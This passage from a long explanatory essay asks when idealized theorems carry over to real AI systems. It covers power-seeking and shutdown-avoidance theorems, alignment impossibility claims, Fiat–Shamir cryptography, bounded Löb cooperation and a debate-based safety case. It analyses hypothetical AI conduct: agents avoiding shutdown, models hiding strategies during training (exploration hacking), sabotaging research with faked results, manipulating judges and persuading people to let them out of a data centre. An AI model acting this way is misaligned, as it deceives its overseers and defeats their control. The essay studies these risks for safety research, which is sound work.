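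The proof works by swapping rewards. For every assignment in which A is best, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives an assignment in which B is best. This swap alone shows that going right is optimal in at least half the cases. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to three quarters, in an example with the same proportions, by also using the swaps with C and D. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

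In the general theorem, a state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect to earn from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem in terms of the futures available from each state. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, then the first state has at least as much power as the second under most rearrangements of the rewards, however much the agent discounts the future.

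Although the theorems predict danger, they have the same weakness as a safety guarantee, because they carry over to real systems only if real agents behave like optimal ones. A less capable agent might not work out that it should avoid being switched off. An impossibility result can carry over because real agents are less capable than ideal ones.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), described optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize highly intelligent agents. Turner later changed position and called it a serious error to have dismissed a critic who thought studying optimal policies was misguided. The critic argued that an optimal policy is like a cheat sheet listing the best action in every situation, which has little to do with how a skilled agent makes decisions. Turner still found the theorems interesting, but as statements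 about the goals an agent uses in its own planning.

Turner and Tadepalli had already shown that optimality is not essential. Their version requires an agent to be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to any of several others. In the example with four outcomes, suppose an agent finds the best outcome 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it still goes right three quarters of the time. But the theorem does not apply to an agent that has learned to go left whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained system is retargetable in the relevant way.

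### Goals that training leaves open

Three quarters of the reward assignments favour going right, but that does not make going right 75% likely, because developers do not pick an assignment at random and may deliberately reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asks how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. They leave a large gap, because an agent can keep its options open without taking power from people or harming anyone, as the agent that goes right does in the example.

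The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion even after assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found that rational agents would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more options later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources, and he thought these biases at best weakly support the prediction of a catastrophe.

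Defenders can reply that developers choose the rewards but not the goal that an agent learns from them. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assumed that an agent learns a random one of the goals consistent with its rewards in training. They proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation that differs enough from training.

Suppose that, with the four outcomes, training reveals only that B is better than C. Twelve of the 24 assignments are consistent with this, and A is best in 3 of them, so going right is still optimal in the other 9. If training reveals only that A is better than both B and C, 8 assignments remain and A is best in 6, so the agent will usually accept being switched off. The result depends heavily on whether training covers shutdown.

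The assumption that the agent picks at random among the goals consistent with its training rewards is doubtful. The CoinRun agents generally learned to go right, although getting the coin fitted their rewards equally well. Training makes some consistent goals more likely than others, so shutdown-avoiding goals could be more or less common than one would expect from counting them. The theorems are a reason to test for power-seeking in situations that training did not cover, but they do not give its probability.

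### General impossibility claims

Some researchers argue that alignment is impossible for almost any capable system. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents five supposed barriers: safe systems are too rare to find and too hard to check, safety takes too much data to learn and too much memory to store, and training for capability undermines safety. Yao treats each barrier as sufficient by itself.

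According to the rarity argument, safe neural networks have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being safe. Yao calls a network safe if it keeps a certain margin from its decision boundary, and says that this margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. These assumptions contradict the theorem in general, so the problem is a mistake in the proof rather than a failure to transfer. For example, if the required margin is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, all networks with sufficiently similar parameters also have margins above 0.1, so the safe networks have positive measure.

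Yao's own experiment also gives little support to the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%, or about 1 in 270) had a probability of causing harm below the chosen limit of 1%, so the experiment is a poor illustration of a set that nobody could ever hit. It does not directly refute the theorem, because it uses a looser definition of safety.

For the argument about checking, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that reads m bits and acts safely if they make the formula true. The system is always safe only if every input makes the formula true, and deciding this for all formulas is a famously hard problem. The proof applies when the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao says society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, which is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs,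 and a computer could try them all. For larger systems, the proof does not cover an error rate of one in a billion. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would show with 99% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a billion, if the tests resembled real use.

Yao replies that average error rates give little reassurance when a capable AI system may search for the rare input on which a safeguard fails. This is a strong objection to relying on random tests. But it does not defend the hardness result, which concerns the worst system anyone could build as well as the worst input, because developers can choose which system to build even though they cannot choose what it will encounter.

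*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues from Turing's theorem that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but that developers might still build particular systems together with proofs that they are aligned. Similarly, no method can decide whether every program will stop, but a program that counts to ten clearly will. Restricting the design in this way lets developers check whether a system is safe, but the system may still fail the check. It is also unclear whether a system restricted enough to check would be as useful as today's neural networks, which developers do not design with such proofs in mind.

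Großmann's argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* is more careful than the title suggests. He cites results showing that verification is hard or impossible for several kinds of program and neural network, but acknowledges that these results concern the worst case and that restricted systems might still be verifiable. He argues that the worst case is still the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That is correct, but most developers need a guarantee for one system, which the results he cites do not rule out.

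An artificial example is still not a good reason to dismiss a worst-case result. Großmann cites Sarah Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Nobody has shown that ordinary models have this property. But the first protocols that failed under the Fiat–Shamir transform were artificial too, and 22 years later cryptographers found the same failure in a protocol that a company was using.

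Großmann's argument that alignment is not sufficient does not depend on worst cases in this way. He argues that individually aligned AI systems can produce harmful results together. One clear example would refute the claim that a group of aligned systems is always aligned as a whole. He cites a study in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the results give reason for concern about current systems but are not yet counterexamples.

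He also points out that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times. This calculation doesn't require an idealized agent, but it does assume that the measured failure rate stays the same in use. Whether a thousand failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does and whether people can repair it.

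## Conditions under which an idealized result transfers

A theorem about an idealized model supports a claim about a real system only if something connects the two. A condition that justifies the step is a *transfer criterion*. Researchers have not agreed on a list of such criteria, but published work in cryptography, logic and AI oversight supplies at least five:

- *Existence*: some concrete object provably has the property that the theorem assumes.
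- *Error tolerance*: the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumption becomes less accurate.
- *Resource bounds*: the result still holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.
- *Measurability*: people can test the assumption in the setting where they will rely on it.
- *Coverage*: the theorem's definition of safety includes the harm at issue.

### Hash functions with a provable property

No hash function can replace a random oracle in every scheme, but a particular protocol may need only a little of what a random oracle provides. In a three-message proof, the prover first sends a message α. If the statement is false, a challenge is *bad* for α when some response would make the verifier accept. The Fiat–Shamir transform uses the hash h(α) as the challenge, so a cheating prover must find an α for which h(α) is bad. The transform is sound for this protocol if finding such an α is infeasible.

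This is correlation intractability for one kind of relation. Canetti and colleagues proved in 1998 that no hash family has this property for every evasive relation, but their result does not rule out having it for a narrower class of relations. According to *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021), cryptographers could achieve it only for very simple relations until 2016.

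Canetti, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fiat-Shamir*, constructed suitable hash functions from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose each α has only one bad challenge, f(α). One version of the construction then works like this:

1. The hash function's public seed contains an encrypted program. In normal use it is a dummy.
2. To hash α, anyone runs the encrypted program on α. The result is an encrypted bit, and this ciphertext is the hash.
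3. For the proof, the cryptographers imagine a different program in the seed. It computes f(α), decrypts it as if it were a ciphertext, and outputs the opposite bit.
4. With that program, h(α) and f(α) decrypt to opposite bits. They can never be equal, so cheating is impossible.

Nobody without the key can tell which program the seed contains. A prover who managed to cheat would reveal that the seed contained the dummy program, and so would break the encryption. This reasoning requires f(α) to be quick to compute, because otherwise nobody could check whether the prover had succeeded. It also requires the encryption to stay secure when it encrypts its own key, because the program in step 3 contains that key.

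Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian soon removed that second requirement. Their hash functions depend only on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Their theorem is compatible with the 1998 result because the designers first limit how long f may take to compute and then choose a hash family to suit that limit. The theorem does not cover the 1998 relation, which pairs each seed with its own hash and so can't be defined until the family is chosen.

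### Protocols with many bad challenges

A protocol by Manuel Blum has only one bad challenge. The prover claims that a map has a route that visits every town once and returns to the start. It shuffles the names of the towns and commits to the shuffled map. The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see either the whole map or only the route. If no route exists, the prover can prepare for only one of these requests. Running 128 copies of the protocol side by side gives 2¹²⁸ possible sets of challenges, and still at most one is bad. If the commitments are encryptions, anyone with the key can decrypt them and work out which one.

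Most protocols are less convenient. In one by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, the prover claims that a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The verifier picks a link and checks the colours at its ends. If the network has ten links and the prover's colouring fails on one, nine of the ten challenges are bad, meaning that the prover would pass them. With 100 copies of the protocol, a cheating prover has about one chance in 38,000 of passing, but there are 9¹⁰⁰ bad sets of challenges, or more than 10⁹⁵, and the 2019 methods could handle only a modest number.

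Holmgren and colleagues solved this by hashing α to a short string and then stretching the string with an error-correcting code. They designed the code so that only a few short strings turn into bad sets of challenges and a program can list those strings. The earlier hash functions can avoid a list that short. The method covers repeated versions of every protocol in which the prover commits to data and opens the parts the verifier selects, provided the commitment scheme is suitable.

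The theorem also covers repeated versions of GKR, the protocol that cryptographers broke in 2025. The two results do not conflict, because the attack was on the version that companies use, in which the prover makes a short commitment to a secret input. The theorem concerns the original version, which has no secret input, and it uses a hash function chosen for the protocol.

Cryptographers are still extending these results. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) covers certain multi-round proofs in which the verifier reads only parts of each message. The result requires an efficient way to tell whether an unfinished exchange is "doomed", meaning that the verifier will end up rejecting it. *Correlation Intractability for all Batched Relations* (Abram, Malavolta and Roy, 2026) gives the first such hash function whose complexity does not depend on the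 relation's complexity. This is closer to practice, where engineers do not design a new hash function for each protocol.

Whether a safe hash function exists can also depend on the protocol's other parts. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, studied Micali's short certificates, the CS proofs from the 1998 counterexample. With some commitment schemes, these certificates are unsound whichever hash function is used. Guan and Yogev proved that the certificates are sound without a random oracle when used with another kind of commitment, assuming that LWE is hard and that such commitments exist. Under those assumptions, no single attack can succeed against every choice of components.

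Resemblance to a random oracle is a poor measure of whether a hash function is good enough for a particular protocol. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, proves that one well-known identification scheme, in which a user proves knowledge of a secret key, stays sound even if the "hash function" just writes its input in binary. The difficulty of cheating comes entirely from the rest of the scheme. For other common protocols, the paper proves that the hash function must itself be hard to attack.

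These theorems have two practical weaknesses. First, the hash functions are often too slow, and Arnon and Yogev say that nearly all systems with short proofs still rely on the random oracle model. Second, the theorems depend on unproved assumptions about lattices, the regular grids of points behind LWE. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind used in ordinary LWE. That is reassuring, but widely believed assumptions can fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did when it was refuted a month earlier.

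### The barrier to a universal hash function

Goldwasser and Kalai's 2003 counterexample shows that no single hash function works for every protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan conjectured that one hash function does work for all three-message protocols that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

*Why "Fiat-Shamir for Proofs" Lacks a Proof?* (Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, 2013) showed that the usual method cannot prove this conjecture. Most assumptions in cryptography amount to the claim that no efficient player can win a certain game, such as factoring a large number. To prove a hash function secure, cryptographers typically show how to use any attacker who can break it, as a black box, to win the game.

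Bitansky and colleagues described an attacker that breaks the hash function but needs unlimited computing power. They then described an efficient program whose answers nobody can tell apart from the attacker's just by asking questions. If the usual kind of proof existed, it would give a way to win the game with the attacker's help, and the same method would work with the program's help. An efficient player could then win, so the assumption would be false.

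This leaves open whether a universal hash function exists, though Bitansky and colleagues call the conjecture "highly believable". Canetti and five colleagues constructed one in 2018 from an unusually strong assumption about encryption, according to *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof Even in the Presence of Shared Entanglement* (2022). But even such a function would not necessarily protect the version of GKR that companies use, because its short commitments are secure only against provers with limited computing power.

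### Adding the attack to the model

When no one can prove that a suitable hash function exists, cryptographers can extend the idealized model to include the known attacks. Arnon and Yogev did this for their puzzle-based version of the Fiat–Shamir transform by letting the circuit query the random oracle.

The puzzle is to build a tree of hashes with many leaves. A hash of the tree's root then selects 128 leaves at random, and the solver must show that each is correct. A cheater who computed only half the leaves would pass with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ queries in total, but does at most a quarter of the full work after seeing the puzzle, succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻⁶⁸.

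Such a proof is weaker than an existence result. It blocks known attacks but leaves part of the real system's security unproved, as does Fenzi's remedy for attacks through programs.

### How errors add up

Most alignment theorems assume something that is at best approximately true, so it matters how fast the guarantee weakens. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each step is wrong with probability 1%, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the errors are independent, the whole argument is correct with probability

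0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To make it correct 95% of the time, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.05%.

Independent errors are fairly easy to reduce. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the argument is fully correct 97% of the time. But voting doesn't reduce the error rate if all three people make the same mistakes.

If errors aren't independent, we can infer very little about whole arguments from an error rate of 1% per step. The errors could all fall in the same 1% of arguments, leaving the other 99% fully correct, or every argument could contain exactly one error, leaving none fully correct. A debater trained to win has a reason to get an error into every argument, by steering each one to a question that people get wrong. Systematic errors can therefore leave far fewer arguments fully correct than the 37% expected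 with independent errors, even if the average error rate stays at 1%.

A theorem can allow for assumptions that hold only approximately by specifying how much error it tolerates. Debate theorems require stability, so that a few wrong sub-claims do not change the conclusion. Nayebi's bound on corrigibility failures grows in proportion to the agent's errors in one round, but it grows very quickly over many rounds. The repaired method for adding noise to private statistics transfers more reliably because a published standard limits the rounding errors, while no comparable standard exists for human judgment.

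### Löb's theorem for limited reasoners

Some results assume reasoners with unlimited time, and researchers have occasionally removed that assumption. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) does so for a theorem about systems that reason about their own proofs.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. A reliable system therefore cannot prove its own reliability for every statement, because if it did so for a false p, it would also prove p.

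The theorem has a surprising consequence for two programs that can read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate. FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. One would expect both proof searches to fail, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

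Earlier versions of this result allowed proofs of any length, so no computer could run the agents. Critch's FairBot has a limit k and considers only proofs of at most k characters. To make the theorem work with such limits, he had to add several things:

- *A realistic measure of length.* He counted characters instead of lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.
- *Compact notation.* The usual notation of Peano Arithmetic writes a number n with about n symbols, so the number 10¹⁰⁰ would not fit in a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ characters. In binary it takes 333 digits.
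- *An expansion function, E.* If a statement has a proof of k characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists using at most E(k) characters.
- *A growth condition.* The limit on proof length, f(k), has to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k.
- *A self-referring sentence with a parameter.* This lets one proof cover all values of k, instead of a separate proof for each.

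The bounded theorem then applies to a statement p(k), such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If the system proves, for every k, that a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters would make p(k) true, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The argument runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can also prove that this short proof exists. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k), which stays within f(k) characters because of the growth condition.
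3. By the theorem's premise, p(k) is then true. The system has now proved "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true", which is ψ(k) itself.
4. This proof is the same for every k apart from the number k, which takes only about log k characters to write. It is therefore short once k is large enough, so p(k) is true.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Earlier computable agents had cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one program's code could make them defect.

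This success is limited because the theorem does not give the threshold, so it does not establish that FairBot cooperates for any particular k. The theorem also bounds the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, far too many to search one by one. The result therefore holds for programs that could run in principle, but a practical version would also need an efficient way to find the proof.

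### Testing the assumption and including the harm

Assumptions about people are harder to check than assumptions about proof lengths. Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure errors without independent access to the truth, and his objection applies to any theorem that involves a human judge.

Geoffrey Irving suggested a partial answer while discussing debate on a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Newtonian physics is wrong in general, but long before physicists had a better theory, they knew the speeds and scales at which they had tested it. Similarly, a debater could argue that a question lies outside the range in which people have tested human judgment, and the protocol would then give no answer. This would make AI systems less useful, and Irving accepted that the approach would fail if surviving in a competitive world required answers to those questions.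 It also assumes that people can recognize the limits of their own judgment, which Wei Dai doubts for philosophical questions.

Testing cannot help if the theorem leaves out the harm in question, as the security proof for Wi-Fi did. A theorem about honesty could have the same gap if it defined "honest" as giving correct answers, because an AI system can meet that definition while choosing true statements that mislead.

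### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Engineers use safety cases to organize many kinds of evidence, and can also use them to record which steps of the argument nobody has proved. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company.

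The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developers have trained it through debate, and the argument that it is safe has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by any change of strategy.
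2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε during use, because developers keep training the system through debate.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues attach evidence to each claim, along with *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine it. Where they have no evidence, they leave the box in their diagram blank.

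The largest gap is in the first claim. A model might avoid exploring some strategies, such as giving a strong counterargument that it is hiding from people. Training cannot reward a strategy that the model never tries, so the debate could settle far from the equilibrium that the theorem describes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want a guarantee that the model is not giving up large rewards in this way, but say that nobody yet knows how to get one. They call their view that this is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch".

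The second claim connects the debate theorems to whether the system's answers are true. Nobody can check the hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each endpoint. The developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right. A theorem could establish that the answers nearly match if the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, but whether the process is usually right depends on the human judge.

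Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out in training and worry mainly about systematic ones. They also mention that a debater might use the same word with different meanings in two sub-claims, so that each is true but the conclusion does not follow. Judges could miss this even if they made no mistakes on the individual questions. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that useful arguments are stable, so that condition has not been shown to hold either.

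The fourth claim is meant to make a small error rate acceptable. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in each run and at most 0.1% of them are bad. Then it takes at most 10 bad actions, so it cannot complete a form of sabotage that requires 50. But if 0.1% is only an average over many runs, the system could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. The developers therefore need a limit that holds in every run, and they have to prevent runs from coordinating. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about which errors the system makes, but their list of ways to cause harm may be incomplete. For example, they say their checks might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading.

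The sketch shows unusually clearly what work remains. Its overall conclusion is that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Prover-estimator debate, still unpublished when the sketch was written, has since provided a theorem for part of the second claim. The theorem does not establish that training finds the right equilibrium or that human judgments are good enough.

### Objections to the safety case

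A commenter on UK AISI's post argued that the sketch moves most of the alignment problem into the assumption about exploration. Suppose an AI system knows a long password that people can check but could never guess. Ordinary training will almost never reward the system for revealing the password, because the system will almost never reveal it by chance. A method that solved every such case would make the system share anything it knows that people can verify, which may be nearly as hard as aligning it. This is a strong objection to using the sketch for very capable systems, though the commenter thought developers could handle some cases at lower levels of capability.

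The same commenter doubted that developers could tell when training had gone far enough. Debaters might keep improving for as long as training continued, with no obvious point at which they had reached the required equilibrium.

Another commenter expected two highly capable debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. The debaters might also persuade people to let them out of the data centre, and then the fourth claim would fail. One of the sketch's authors agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest and that the sketch did not sufficiently emphasize the risk of people abandoning the setup. The author replied that debate with many levels may favour honesty, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and cannot hide it among other claims. That is plausible, but experiments have not yet tested it with debaters this capable.

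Safety cases in general have two problems. All of a case's main claims must be true, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If developers are 90% confident in each of four claims and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% confident in the conclusion. A safety case also has to argue that its list of possible failures is complete. Buhl and colleagues would support this with expert analysis and with teams that look for flaws, but these people can still overlook a failure. These problems mean that a complete diagram is not proof of safety, but they are no reason to leave the assumptions unwritten.

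### The criteria applied

The table below applies the five criteria to the main theorems and experiments. A criterion can be met in theory even if no system in use meets it.

| Argument | Existence | Error tolerance | Resource bounds | Measurability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random oracle proofs | No hash function qualifies | No general guarantee | Met | Only by trying attacks | Usually met |
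| Fiat–Shamir with correlation-intractable hash functions | Met for certain protocols, if lattice problems are hard | Met, with negligible failure | Met, but often slow | By attacking the lattice problems | Met for false proofs, not for coding slips |
| Off-switch game | No human is flawless | Small human errors matter once the robot is nearly certain | Assumes an ideal robot | Partly, through human error rates | Omits programming errors |
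| Corrigibility theorems | Not shown for any trained model | Good for one round, poor for many | Allows imperfect planning | Nobody can observe the worst error | Obedient agents can still do harm |
| Prover-estimator debate | A good estimator exists, but training may not find it | Only for stable arguments | Met in theory | Only where people know the answers | Omits misleading true statements |
| Critch's theorem | Met above an unknown threshold | Needs exact proofs | Met for proof length, not search time | Programs can read each other's code | Covers cooperation in one game |
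| Guaranteed safe AI | No adequate model of people or bodies | Risk grows with the number of steps | Proofs look feasible, but large world models do not | Monitoring can test the world model | Depends on the specification |
| Toy environments | Met, since the agents exist | Unknown | Met | Models may recognize tests | Only harms the designers planned for |
| Lower bound on agreement | Hard cases exist, but human values may not be among them | Allows approximate agreement | Met, since limits make agreement harder | Nobody has measured how far real values overlap | Disagreement need not cause harm |
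| Power-seeking theorems | Trained agents may not be retargetable | Does not need perfect agents | Met for retargetable agents | By testing shutdown in new situations | Keeping options open need not cause harm |
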